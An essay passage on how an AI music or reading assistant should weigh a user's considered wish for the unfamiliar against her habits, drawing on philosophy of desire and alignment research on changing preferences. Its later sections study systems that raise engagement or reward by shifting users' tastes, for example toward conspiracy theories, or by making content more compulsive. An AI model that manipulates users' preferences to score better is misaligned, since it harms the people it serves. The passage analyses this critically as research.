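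The political studies apply most directly to news, but an opposing view can already be very familiar. Someone who argues about politics with her brother-in-law every Christmas may learn nothing from another of his favourite columnists. She would find a report on fishing in Senegal much less familiar.

Levitt's results on life choices apply to people hesitating over a known option. A user who asks an assistant to suggest careers she has never considered is at an earlier stage. She can try an evening class or talk to somebody in the job before she has to decide anything, which risks far less than resigning on the toss of a coin.

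### Signs that the wish is more than talk

Four signs can help distinguish a considered wish from a passing remark: the wish is specific, it persists, the person gives something up for it, and they still have it after experiencing the result. None is conclusive, and some are better evidence that the wish is sincere than that it is well informed.

Hanna can make a specific request without naming particular books or records. "One record a week from a country I've never heard music from, on Sunday mornings" commits her to more than "surprise me" does. The students who named particular snacks for particular weeks came close to the variety they had predicted. Hanna can also tell more easily whether a specific request was a mistake, because by the third Sunday she will know whether she looks forward to the records.

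A wish that lasts for months is less likely to reflect one dull evening. Gullo (2019) found that people's taste for variety changes over the day along with their bodily arousal, so an assistant should not read too much into one late-night request. Failing to act on a wish straight away is weak evidence against it. Among participants in Levitt's coin-toss study who had said they were certain to make a change, fewer than half had done so within two months if the toss came out against it, and only about 80% had if it came out in favour. By six months, though, the participants as a whole had made changes as often as they had predicted. Persistence is also an imperfect sign that someone would welcome the unfamiliar, because a person can make the same bad forecast every month.

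Giving something up for a wish suggests that the wish is sincere, and how much people give up shows how strong it is. Hanna might let an unfamiliar book replace one of her usual recommendations, or buy a concert ticket. But people can badly want something they won't enjoy. O'Brien's participants gave up pay for new experiences that turned out no better than the old ones, and diners trying to look unique may end up with a meal they like less.

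The best evidence comes after the person has tried it. An assistant could ask Hanna soon after she hears a record and again some weeks later, since enjoyment at the time and later memories can differ, and the benefits of a large change may take months to appear. It should also ask whether she wants to continue, because she may dislike one record and still be pleased that she is exploring. (Whether a person's later approval should count if the experience has changed her tastes is a separate problem.)

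By these standards, Hanna's wish is only half tested. She has made the same request twice, a month apart, which suggests some persistence. But she has not yet played the free jazz or opened the poetry, so she has not had to decide whether she still wants the unfamiliar after a record disappoints her.

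## Does a considered wish outrank what a person habitually chooses?

Suppose Hanna's wish passes all four tests. She has asked for one unfamiliar record a week for six months, has given up some of her usual suggestions to make room, and still wants the records after hearing several she disliked. But on most evenings she skips the new record and plays folk. Her assistant has good evidence that she sincerely wants both new records and folk, but it can't tell from her sincerity which should get the last place on a list of five suggestions. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a wish like hers has more authority than the desires it is about.

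### Desires about desires

The debate starts from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) and reprinted both papers in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves them to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has what he calls a second-order volition. He thinks the capacity to form such volitions makes someone a person.

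His main examples are drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. By taking sides, he identifies with that desire and makes it more truly his own, so he can meaningfully say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

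Hanna's habit is nothing like an addiction, but listeners can differ in the same way as these addicts. Three people who play folk every night could have identical listening histories, though one wishes she didn't play it, another has never thought about it, and the third would be dismayed to lose the taste.

It is less clear that Hanna has a volition in Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. Hanna might similarly want to like poetry without wanting to read any. Frankfurt adds that people can't coherently want a desire to move them to act unless they already have that desire. If Hanna is curious about free jazz but usually finds a folk album more appealing, she can want her curiosity to guide her choice. If she has no desire to hear free jazz, she can only wish to acquire one, and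 the assistant would have to help her develop a taste for it.

Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions without serious thought, and he does not claim that they are wise. If Hanna's wish outranks her habit on his account, it is because the wish is more fully hers. It could still be bad for her.

Richard Jeffrey's *Preferences among Preferences* (1974) gives such attitudes a logical notation. As Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains, Jeffrey introduced a connective, "Pref", that can link statements which are themselves about preferences. If F stands for playing folk tonight and J for playing jazz, Hanna's attitudes are:

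F Pref J

(J Pref F) Pref (F Pref J)

The first line ranks two ways of spending the evening, and the second ranks two states of Hanna's taste. She can hold both rankings without contradicting herself, but the notation gives an assistant no reason to act on one rather than the other.

In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) arrived at a similar structure through economics. He criticised economists for defining people's utility by their revealed preferences, because this ignores other evidence about what people want and because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations. He also noted that, because people love variety, a single choice is the wrong thing to study, but that over a sequence of choices it is hard to distinguish inconsistency from a change of taste. This problem affects any system that learns from clicks.

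Sen complained that economists expect one preference ordering to represent a person's welfare, describe their choices and summarise what they think they should do. He wanted a richer structure that included rankings of preference rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives the example of someone who wishes they liked vegetarian food more. That person may order the vegetarian dish while still preferring lamb, because they rank a vegetarian's tastes above their own. Such a ranking can therefore influence behaviour, but that doesn't mean it should always override their ordinary preferences. Edelman builds on Sen's critique by proposing to interview people about their values instead of relying on their choices.

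### Why should a higher desire win?

Watson objects to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is just another desire, so appealing to it in a conflict only adds one more competing desire. Hanna wants folk, and she also wants a different desire to move her to act. Why is the second want more her own than the first? If a third-order desire must back it, then a fourth must back the third, and so on without end.

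Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, writing that when a person commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replies that this is either an arbitrary refusal to continue or an admission that commitment ends the regress, which would make the level of the desire irrelevant. People can, after all, commit themselves to a course of action without first consulting their desires about desires.

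Frankfurt developed the idea further in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), cited as the sequel by Smith and Sayre-McCord in *Desires and Beliefs* (2014). He compares making a commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking it for ever, but can reasonably stop once confident that more checking would give the same answer. A commitment is likewise decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that further accurate inquiry would not change their mind.

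This answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, but it means that a higher desire gets its authority from the person's confidence rather than from being higher. Hanna may lack that confidence. She doesn't know what free jazz will be like on the tenth hearing, so she can hardly be sure that finding out wouldn't change her mind.

Watson instead distinguishes what people value from what they merely desire. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but sees nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that, in a cool and honest moment, they would say make up a good and defensible life. On this view, the important question about Hanna's wish is whether she judges that a life with more unfamiliar music is worth having.

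Watson's account suits a request for the unfamiliar better than Frankfurt's does. Watson points out that people often come to value alternatives they have never desired. They usually start by asking what is worth doing, and only later, if at all, ask which of their desires should prevail. Hanna can judge that Malian music is worth finding out about before she has any desire to hear it.

Hanna may, however, value the folk as well as the jazz, even if she listens to it out of appetite. Watson thinks appetites may be behind some of the most worthwhile parts of a life. People value dinner partly because they get hungry, and would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced it. Hanna may likewise regard her folk evenings as the best part of the week. She would then have too few evenings for two things she values, which is a much more ordinary problem than a conflict between reason and habit.

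Watson also partly answers the worry that the wish comes from social pressure. He describes people who shrink from divorce because of their upbringing, although they see no justification for staying married. In his view, their reluctance doesn't mean they value staying married. Hanna may have picked up the idea that cultivated people read poetry. If that idea only makes her feel guilty and she wouldn't defend it on reflection, it isn't one of her values.

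But social pressure can also shape what people defend on reflection. Watson suggests that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned from birth, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly. He raises this as an objection to Frankfurt but concedes in a footnote that it applies equally to his own theory. Hanna's taste for folk songs may also come from outside influence, since her parents may have played them to her and a streaming service may have recommended more ever since. If outside influence discredits the wish, it should count against the habit as well.

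In 1987, Watson also conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly embrace a course they don't judge to be best. Hanna might think it better to have wide tastes and still be cheerfully and unrepentantly a folk person. Her judgement would be sincere, but it would be odd to say that it represented her and her cheerful attachment to folk didn't.

### What would a fully informed Hanna want?

Peter Railton instead argued in *Facts and Values* (1986) that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. On this view, Hanna's good is what such an idealised Hanna would advise the actual Hanna to want.

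This case requires us to separate the adviser from the person advised, because the improved Hanna already knows what all the free jazz in the world sounds like. Nothing would be unfamiliar to her, so she could hardly want the unfamiliar for herself, but she could still want it for the Hanna who hasn't heard it.

It is uncertain whether she would. She might recommend the Malian guitarist, dismiss the free jazz as a waste of Hanna's time and send her back to three folk albums that she gave up on too soon. O'Brien's experiments on repeated experiences make that last suggestion quite plausible. Such precise advice would also leave Hanna nothing to explore. If part of what she wants is to find things out for herself, a good adviser would have to let her choose some music she won't like.

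In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. To compare two lives fairly, she would have to know what each is like from the inside, and knowing one can make it impossible to know another. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who is unaware of the other options in society. An adviser who remembers those options can't experience that life as the Amish person does. Sobel considers making her forget each life before she starts the next and restoring all the memories at the end, but doubts that she could compare the lives properly even then.

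Hanna's case is milder, but a listener who knows forty traditions cannot hear a folk song as someone who knows only folk music does. The adviser's verdict may therefore depend on what she heard and in what order. What happens when new experiences change the real Hanna's tastes is a further question.

An assistant's more immediate difficulty is that it can only talk to the actual Hanna. Its prediction of what an informed Hanna would want will probably reflect opinions about poetry that its model learned in training. Her own request is better evidence, even though she made it without knowing most of the world's music.

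### Is there a rational self behind the choices?

Many behavioural economists have their own version of the ideal adviser. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it models a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained the psychology of the agent inside.

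They begin with cases in which it is hard to say which choice is the mistake. In one experiment, students who already owned a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the owners' figure is too high or the choosers' too low. In another, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose late in the afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. The time of day seems a poor reason to choose a different snack, but it doesn't follow that the workers really wanted the healthy ones. It is just as hard to say whether Hanna's Sunday requests or her Thursday refusals are the mistake.

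Infante and colleagues then test the idea of a perfected self with a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts still don't settle which is better overall.

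SuperReasoner feels the same inclination as Joe to take whatever is at the front of the display, and Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by acting on it. His choices can therefore depend on the display just as Joe's do. If a rational agent had to have a fixed preference between cake and fruit, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it is hard to see how Joe could have had that preference all along.

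If Hanna had SuperReasoner's powers, she would know how much a folk album would soothe her tonight and what a year of free jazz might lead to. But if nothing determines how to weigh comfort against discovery, she could still choose jazz on Sunday and folk on Thursday without making a mistake.

People can change their minds by reflecting. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices between some gambles broke the axioms of his theory of rational choice. He redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, reversed one of his preferences and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues respond that he had found preferences he was willing to live with, and that another line of thought might have led him to different ones. Hanna, too, may be forming a preference when she reflects on a Sunday rather than discovering one she already had.

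This is a serious defence of the familiar, because Hanna enjoys folk, knows what she is choosing, and needn't believe anything false to choose it again. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. If Hanna had skipped the guitar record because her assistant had wrongly labelled it heavy metal, that would be a similar mistake. But folk and jazz have no objective ranking like the ranking of electricity tariffs by price.

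The argument works better against economists than against Hanna. The economists infer a person's supposed true preferences by removing imperfections from her choices, whereas Hanna has said what she wants. Her wish on Sunday is as much a part of her ordinary psychology as her choice on Thursday. Infante and colleagues give good grounds for denying that the Sunday wish reveals the real Hanna, but the same reasoning applies to her clicks.

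*The Econ within or the Econ above* probably offers the strongest reply, which is that people can make mistakes even if they have no inner rational agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Suppose Hanna intends to play an unfamiliar record every week, knows that this requires her to put one on, and never does. Her attitudes clash, and one can say so without assuming there is a perfect reasoner inside her.

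That seems right, but it supports the wish less than it first appears to. Hanna could remove the clash by playing the jazz or by dropping the plan, and coherence alone gives her no reason to prefer either. There may be no clash if she only likes the idea of jazz, because a wish, unlike an intention, doesn't commit her to acting on it.

The critics also need an alternative to purified preferences. Thoma (2020) asks how economists can measure welfare without paternalism if people's choices shift with seemingly irrelevant details. Sugden proposes respecting people's choices, and their opportunities to choose, without asking which preferences lie behind those choices. For Hanna, this would mean keeping both the folk and the jazz easy to access.

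But an assistant with five suggestions to make is like the cafeteria manager, who has to put something at the front of the counter. Respecting whatever Hanna ends up choosing does not determine what the assistant should show her first. Her request can help settle that, and the assistant can act on it without deciding whether her request or her habits reflect who she really is.

### Standards for the job

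In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems in general. They argue that most work on making AI behave as people want assumes that a system should satisfy its user's preferences. Researchers often treat those preferences as a single quantity that people try to maximise when they choose, with some random error. An assistant built on that assumption might treat Hanna's request as a random error in expressing a strong preference for folk.

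Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and between contexts. People may also have values that they can't trade off on a common scale, and comfort and discovery are perhaps like this for Hanna. If her preferences conflict in this way, it is unclear what aligning an assistant with them would mean. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, and have the people with a stake in it negotiate and agree on what that ideal involves.

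A good librarian may be a useful model. If a reader who borrows only crime novels asks for something different, the librarian would find her some Portuguese poetry and perhaps mention that one of the books is difficult. It would be strange to refuse because of her past loans, or to hide the crime novels because of her request. The librarian can help her without a theory about which of her desires are truly her own.

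Agreeing on the standard would be harder than it sounds. If Hanna returns two books of poetry unread, some people would want the librarian to suggest a third and others would find that impertinent. Authors and musicians also have an interest in the answer, since it affects whose work gets recommended. A single standard might also suit most users but fail the few who want a persistent assistant, unless it lets them ask for one.

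Whoever writes the standard still has to decide how much weight to give a request against a habit, but there are fairly modest grounds for favouring the request. Hanna addressed her request, unlike her habit, to the assistant. She also needs more help with the request, because she can find folk albums by herself but doesn't know where to look for other music.

### Another month of folk

Suppose Hanna repeats her request after another month of playing mostly folk. The table shows what the assistant should do under each position, and what would justify a different response.

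| Position | What the assistant would do | What would change the response |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reveal preferences | Suggest more folk | Hanna starts to play other music |
| A desire she identifies with is more her own | Put unfamiliar music first, if she has sided with her curiosity | She is undecided, or is happy with her habit |
| Values matter, whatever their level | Offer unfamiliar music if she thinks it worthwhile, alongside any folk she also values | She wouldn't defend the wish in a cool moment |
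| A fully informed Hanna should advise | Suggest whatever that adviser would want for her, which may be folk | Better information about what would suit her |
| No rational self lies behind her choices | Keep both kinds of music easy to reach, correct factual mistakes and treat neither choice as an error | She chooses differently |
| Her attitudes should fit together | Point out the mismatch and let her change either the plan or the habit | She never really intended to listen |
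| A good assistant meets the standards of its role | Do what she asked, describe the music honestly and leave the folk available | People agree on a different standard |

The table has no row for rankings of rankings because Jeffrey and Sen give a way to describe Hanna's conflict but don't say how to resolve it. An assistant that follows them would at least record her wish separately from her listening, so that a month of folk music doesn't erase it.

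Only the first position has the assistant disregard Hanna's request altogether, and it has the weakest support because it depends on ignoring everything she says. The others disagree most about what to do when she keeps skipping the records. If she has identified with her curiosity, her refusals are a reason to help her act on it, perhaps by suggesting something easier than free jazz. If she has no truer self, her refusals are simply choices, and the assistant should keep offering the music without treating each folk album as a lapse.

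These arguments therefore justify giving the wish a place on the list, but none of them shows that a considered wish always outranks a habit. They also give the assistant no reason to remove the folk unless Hanna asks for that too.

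## What if the new experience changes what the person wants?

Suppose Hanna finally plays the free jazz. After a few months she loves it, folk sounds thin to her, and she thanks her assistant. Her tastes have changed since she made the request, which complicates what looks like a success. Someone who asks for the unfamiliar may judge the result by standards she acquired from it, whereas someone who asks for a good plumber judges the plumber by much the same standards she had before.

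How much this matters depends on what changes. Suppose Hanna also asks for religious and political writers she has never taken seriously, and a year later she has joined a strict religious community and is glad about that too. Her earlier self might not have minded losing a taste for folk, but she would have been horrified by the community.

### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes two ways in which an experience can change someone. An epistemically transformative experience teaches people what something is like when they could not have learned it any other way. A personally transformative experience changes their core preferences or goals. Her main example, having a first child, is both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, a first taste of vegemite is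 probably only epistemically transformative.

Such experiences are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Hanna can't assign a value to loving free jazz if she doesn't know what that is like. Even if she could, her values might have changed by the time it happened.

Some critics reply that people can reason from similar experiences. Someone offered an unfamiliar yellow grape can make a decent guess from green and red ones. Others imagine a mystery box that pleases everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems sensible to look. Paul answers that people who rely on others' verdicts aren't choosing based on what the experience will be like for them, which is what people usually care about in personal decisions. Her answer is persuasive about religion, since it would be odd to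 adopt a faith because most converts report being happy. It is much less persuasive about a record, because a friend's recommendation is a good reason to listen for an hour.

Learning to like difficult music is therefore a mild case at most, while religious conversion is a standard example of transformation. But small steps can add up to a large change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about love: a relationship of several decades transforms people, though no single coffee or dinner does. Hanna could likewise agree to read one essay a week and gradually become religious without ever deciding to. An assistant that asked for her consent to each essay would never have asked whether she wanted to become religious, which is the change that matters most.

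### Reaching for a value one can't yet see

Paul suggests that a person can make these choices rationally by acting on a higher-order preference for acquiring new preferences, which seems to fit Hanna. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), which draws on her book *Aspiration* (2018), Callard objects that this reason is "paradoxically promiscuous", because it supports having a child and emigrating equally well. Hanna's general wish for the unfamiliar has the same defect, since it supports free jazz, Portuguese poetry and a doomsday sect equally well.

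Callard looks for more specific reasons by distinguishing two ways of changing oneself. In self-cultivation, people change to serve values they already have. Callard gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary because she valued being a good guest, and she could see in advance what she would gain. In aspiration, people try to acquire a value they don't yet have. Her example is Bill, who has never cared for classical music but takes a class, listens to a piece every night and buys a symphony subscription. He isn't doing this to relax or seem sophisticated, but if he says he is doing it for the value of the music, he sounds unconvincing, because he can't yet appreciate that value.

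In the earlier *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that people like Bill act on a distinctive kind of reason. They have some sense of a value, know that their grasp of it is defective and want to understand it better. This is more specific than a wish for new preferences, because Bill's reason supports pursuing classical music but not emigrating.

If Hanna wants to follow her sister's conversations about jazz, she is self-cultivating, and she can judge by her present values whether she has succeeded. If she suspects there is something in free jazz that she can't yet hear, she is aspiring, and she can't judge her success by her present values.

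Callard also describes what sort of help suits an aspirant. She thinks university students need help to see a value but must do the work of grasping it themselves. In her view, this makes them a poor fit for both the parental model, in which teachers know what is good for students and bring it about, and the consumer model, in which students know what they want and teachers supply it. Her best teacher stared at her intently while she spoke and often replied only, "Another sentence." An assistant following that example would ask Hanna what she heard in the record before explaining what she ought to have heard.

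The same approach would suit Hanna's religious reading, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Callard limits her essay to changes for the better, but a recruit to a sect may also have a dim sense of some great value, work hard to grasp it and look for mentors. Callard's account explains how a change can be a person's own work. Hanna would still need another way to tell whether the value was real.

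### Two Hannas and two plans

A small example shows how the earlier and later selves can disagree. Suppose Hanna scores a month of each kind of music as follows.

| | A month of folk | A month of free jazz |
|---|---|---|
| With her present tastes | 6 | 2 |
| With her tastes after a month of free jazz | 3 | 9 |

Hanna's assistant can plan two months of folk or two months of free jazz. Folk scores 12 and jazz 4 by her present tastes, but jazz scores 18 and folk 6 by the tastes she would acquire. She would not be mistaken to prefer folk now or jazz later.

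Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats such a decision rather like a vote among the selves who make up a life. Each self scores the life as a whole, and the person chooses the option with the best weighted total. If w is the weight on Hanna's later self,

value of a plan = (1 − w) × present self's score + w × later self's score.

If she plays only folk, her tastes stay the same, and her present and later selves both score the plan at 12. If the later self's score gets weight w, the jazz plan is worth 4(1 − w) + 18w = 4 + 14w, which exceeds 12 only if w is more than about 57%.

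Pettigrew deals with uncertainty by looking at how other people's preferences changed. If only half of listeners like Hanna come to love free jazz and the rest keep their old tastes, her later self's expected score for the jazz plan falls from 18 to 11, and the folk plan scores higher whatever the weights. This calculation slightly undervalues the jazz plan, since in practice Hanna could give up after a fortnight.

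Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like third parties and assumes that their scores are comparable. If the new Hanna just marks more generously, so that her 9 means what a 6 used to mean, the jazz plan can at best tie. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but whether any such comparison succeeds is an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

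The method works less well for large changes. Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will destroy his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if that happens, in effect giving his later self no weight. Few people would feel that way about a future self who had stopped liking folk music. If Hanna feels that way about a future self in the religious community, that self's contentment gives her little reason to join.

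### Why later approval proves little

In the example, Hanna prefers the folk plan by 12 to 4 after two months of folk, and the jazz plan by 18 to 6 after two months of jazz. If her assistant asks whether she is glad, she will say yes either way. The assistant can still use her later approval to tell a record that grew on her from one that bored her, but not to show that she should have become a jazz lover, because she would have been just as sincerely glad to remain a folk listener.

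A system could therefore satisfy users by changing their tastes. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates people whose tastes move towards whatever a system recommends, even when they rate it poorly. Exposure alone can then raise engagement. Villiger (2026) points out in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that if a viewer only half enjoys a suggested film, the service can make its predictions more accurate either by revising them or by suggesting similar films until the viewer comes to like such films.

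Unfamiliar experiences may be especially likely to change what a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Hanna's opinions about music she has never heard are bound to be weak and uncertain.

Hanna's later approval counts for more if she has discovered a taste she would have had anyway. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn what they like by trying things, and who learn faster when a platform shows them goods they have rarely consumed. But discovering a taste and acquiring one can feel the same to Hanna, and both would appear as more jazz in her listening history.

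### Eight ways to judge a changing person

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem mathematically. A reward function scores each thing an AI system might do. Most methods for training AI assume that a person's reward function is fixed. The researchers instead let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects their evaluations, and let the system's actions change that state.

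In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would at first score the conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores them at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing them brings the total score to zero after two steps and above zero from the third. Bob's original self never wants to be shown them, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer always wants to see them, so no policy is best by both standards.

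Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | It favours changing people if they then give higher scores |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections to the change count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | It can lock people in, or push them into lives they come to dislike |
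| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | It can't help people improve on that course, and can still allow unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how they develop | It blocks wanted change and may leave the system with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | It makes the system less capable and still allows influence, as with clickbait |
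| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change people's preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | It allows only what no set ranks below doing nothing, which may rule out everything else |

Initial reward can misfire, even though it sounds safe because it takes people as they are. The researchers give an example based on Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

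The plan that real-time reward favours depends on how far ahead the system looks. Over two months, Hanna's folk plan scores 12 and her jazz plan scores 2 + 9 = 11. Over three months, jazz wins by 20 to 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where people have two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing. If their average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always choose to change them.

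A change in what the person wants is welcome when the new experience is free jazz and alarming when it is conspiracy theories, but the calculation is the same. The researchers point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure, so a designer can't find the right objective from the scores alone.

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, comes closest to handling Hanna's request. It rejects the jazz plan because that plan scores below the folk plan on her present tastes. But those scores leave out her wish to broaden her taste, which is also part of her cognitive state. If carrying out that wish is worth 9 points to her now, she scores the jazz plan at 13 and the folk plan at 12, so both Hannas prefer jazz. The same reasoning does not extend to the religious community, because her request to read some unfamiliar writers does not show that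 she would welcome conversion.

### How she wants to be changed

People can also care about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change*, by Franklin and colleagues, calls these attitudes preference-change preferences. They matter even when a person approves of the result, because a good result may not justify the way it was brought about. Franklin and colleagues give the example of subliminal techniques, which leave people unable to understand why they want what they want. Learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable by this standard.

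Hanna might be happy for her assistant to play her jazz and explain it, but object if it slipped a little more saxophone into her folk playlists each week. If it showed her political or religious writers, she might want to know who chose them and to read their best critics too. Her assistant can respect these conditions without knowing what she will come to want, which is a considerable advantage over waiting to see whether she approves. They aren't a complete safeguard, because her preferences about change can change too. For example, a community could persuade her that reading its critics is a sign of weakness.

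Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, since even asking people what they want helps to form the answer. They would judge a system by how its users' preferences develop, including whether they develop from good information, without manipulation and with the users' considered approval. These tests are sensible, but the last one brings back the problem of which self has to approve.

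Hanna could ask her assistant whether joining the community would be good for her. Villiger argues that AI can't settle such transformative choices, even with all her messages and diaries. It could learn how much similar people valued that life, but those would be their values, not hers. It could also extrapolate from her past, but she has never lived that way. Even if it could predict exactly how she would change, she would still have to decide how much weight to give her present and future preferences, which is a question about values that no prediction can answer.

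Villiger sets a demanding standard, because other people's experiences can help Hanna even if they don't reveal her own values. Her assistant could find accounts by people who stayed in the community and people who left. For music, ordinary predictions are good enough, because a bad guess wastes only an hour of her time.

### Withholding the unfamiliar also shapes taste

Continuing to play Hanna folk may not be the safest choice, even if it seems to leave her tastes alone. *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (Knight, 2026) presents a formal model in which enjoyment depends on familiarity, so a service that controls what people hear also controls what they are able to enjoy.

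Two kinds of curator in the model go wrong. One understands how familiarity works but looks only weeks or months ahead, so it gives up on unfamiliar music before listeners have had time to like it. The other treats engagement as a measure of quality. It sees that Hanna skips jazz, concludes that the jazz is bad and stops playing it, so it never sees evidence to the contrary. Its predictions can be almost perfect even when it serves listeners badly, because its own choices keep the predictions true.

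Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that the second curator eventually stops exploring. It may also alternate between a good item that it has overplayed and a mediocre one, without accounting for the fact that a rest would make the good one enjoyable again. In the model, moderate prediction errors improve listeners' long-run welfare because they rest the favourites and give unfamiliar items enough exposure to catch on, but too much randomness makes things worse.

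Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials and no human participants, so the results show what would happen if taste worked as the model assumes. Testing them on people could take decades. Still, the model reveals a weakness in objectives that treat a system's inaction as neutral. If Hanna hears only what her assistant and her streaming service suggest, they are also influencing her taste when she listens to folk for another year.

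Knight recommends that services look further ahead and explore more than seems worthwhile at first. He measures welfare by adding up enjoyment over time, so his total includes the pleasure people get from tastes the service gave them, much as real-time reward does. This seems reasonable for free jazz, which Hanna has asked for and can switch off. But by the same measure, it would be better to press a creed on people who disliked it at first, provided they enjoyed it enough once they believed it.

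## What can an assistant learn about the wish from behaviour?

An assistant can learn something about Hanna's wish from what she does, but only if its designers first assume something about why she does it. Her listening history could equally be that of someone who simply likes folk or someone who would rather hear new music but plays folk out of habit, and a longer history would not tell the two apart. Researchers have proposed several assumptions that would tell them apart, such as that people rate things more thoughtfully than they choose them, or that people come back to whatever serves them well. Each of these assumptions can mislead an assistant about someone like Hanna.

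### When a longer session is a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online service to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps in a bowl. He may want more, or he may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes only by how much the guest has eaten will refill the bowl either way.

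Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and it also decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
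- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item automatically.

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains v − W per item. That interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives:

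expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

These formulas hold for a user who uses the app. If the expected utility of using it would be negative, system 2 keeps the user away, and both quantities are zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Their model can illustrate Hanna's case if we suppose that familiar music is more moreish, though the model is not about unfamiliar things. Let W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8 for both kinds of music, so that system 2 wants five tracks on average.

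| Music | p | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 tracks | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.2 | 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 tracks | 5 − 0.25 = 4.75 |

An assistant that went by listening time would pick the familiar music, although Hanna gets about a fifth as much out of it. If the assistant kept making the music more moreish, her sessions would grow to ten tracks, at p = 5/6, and her utility would fall to zero. The service would record a steady rise in use until she passed that point and quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

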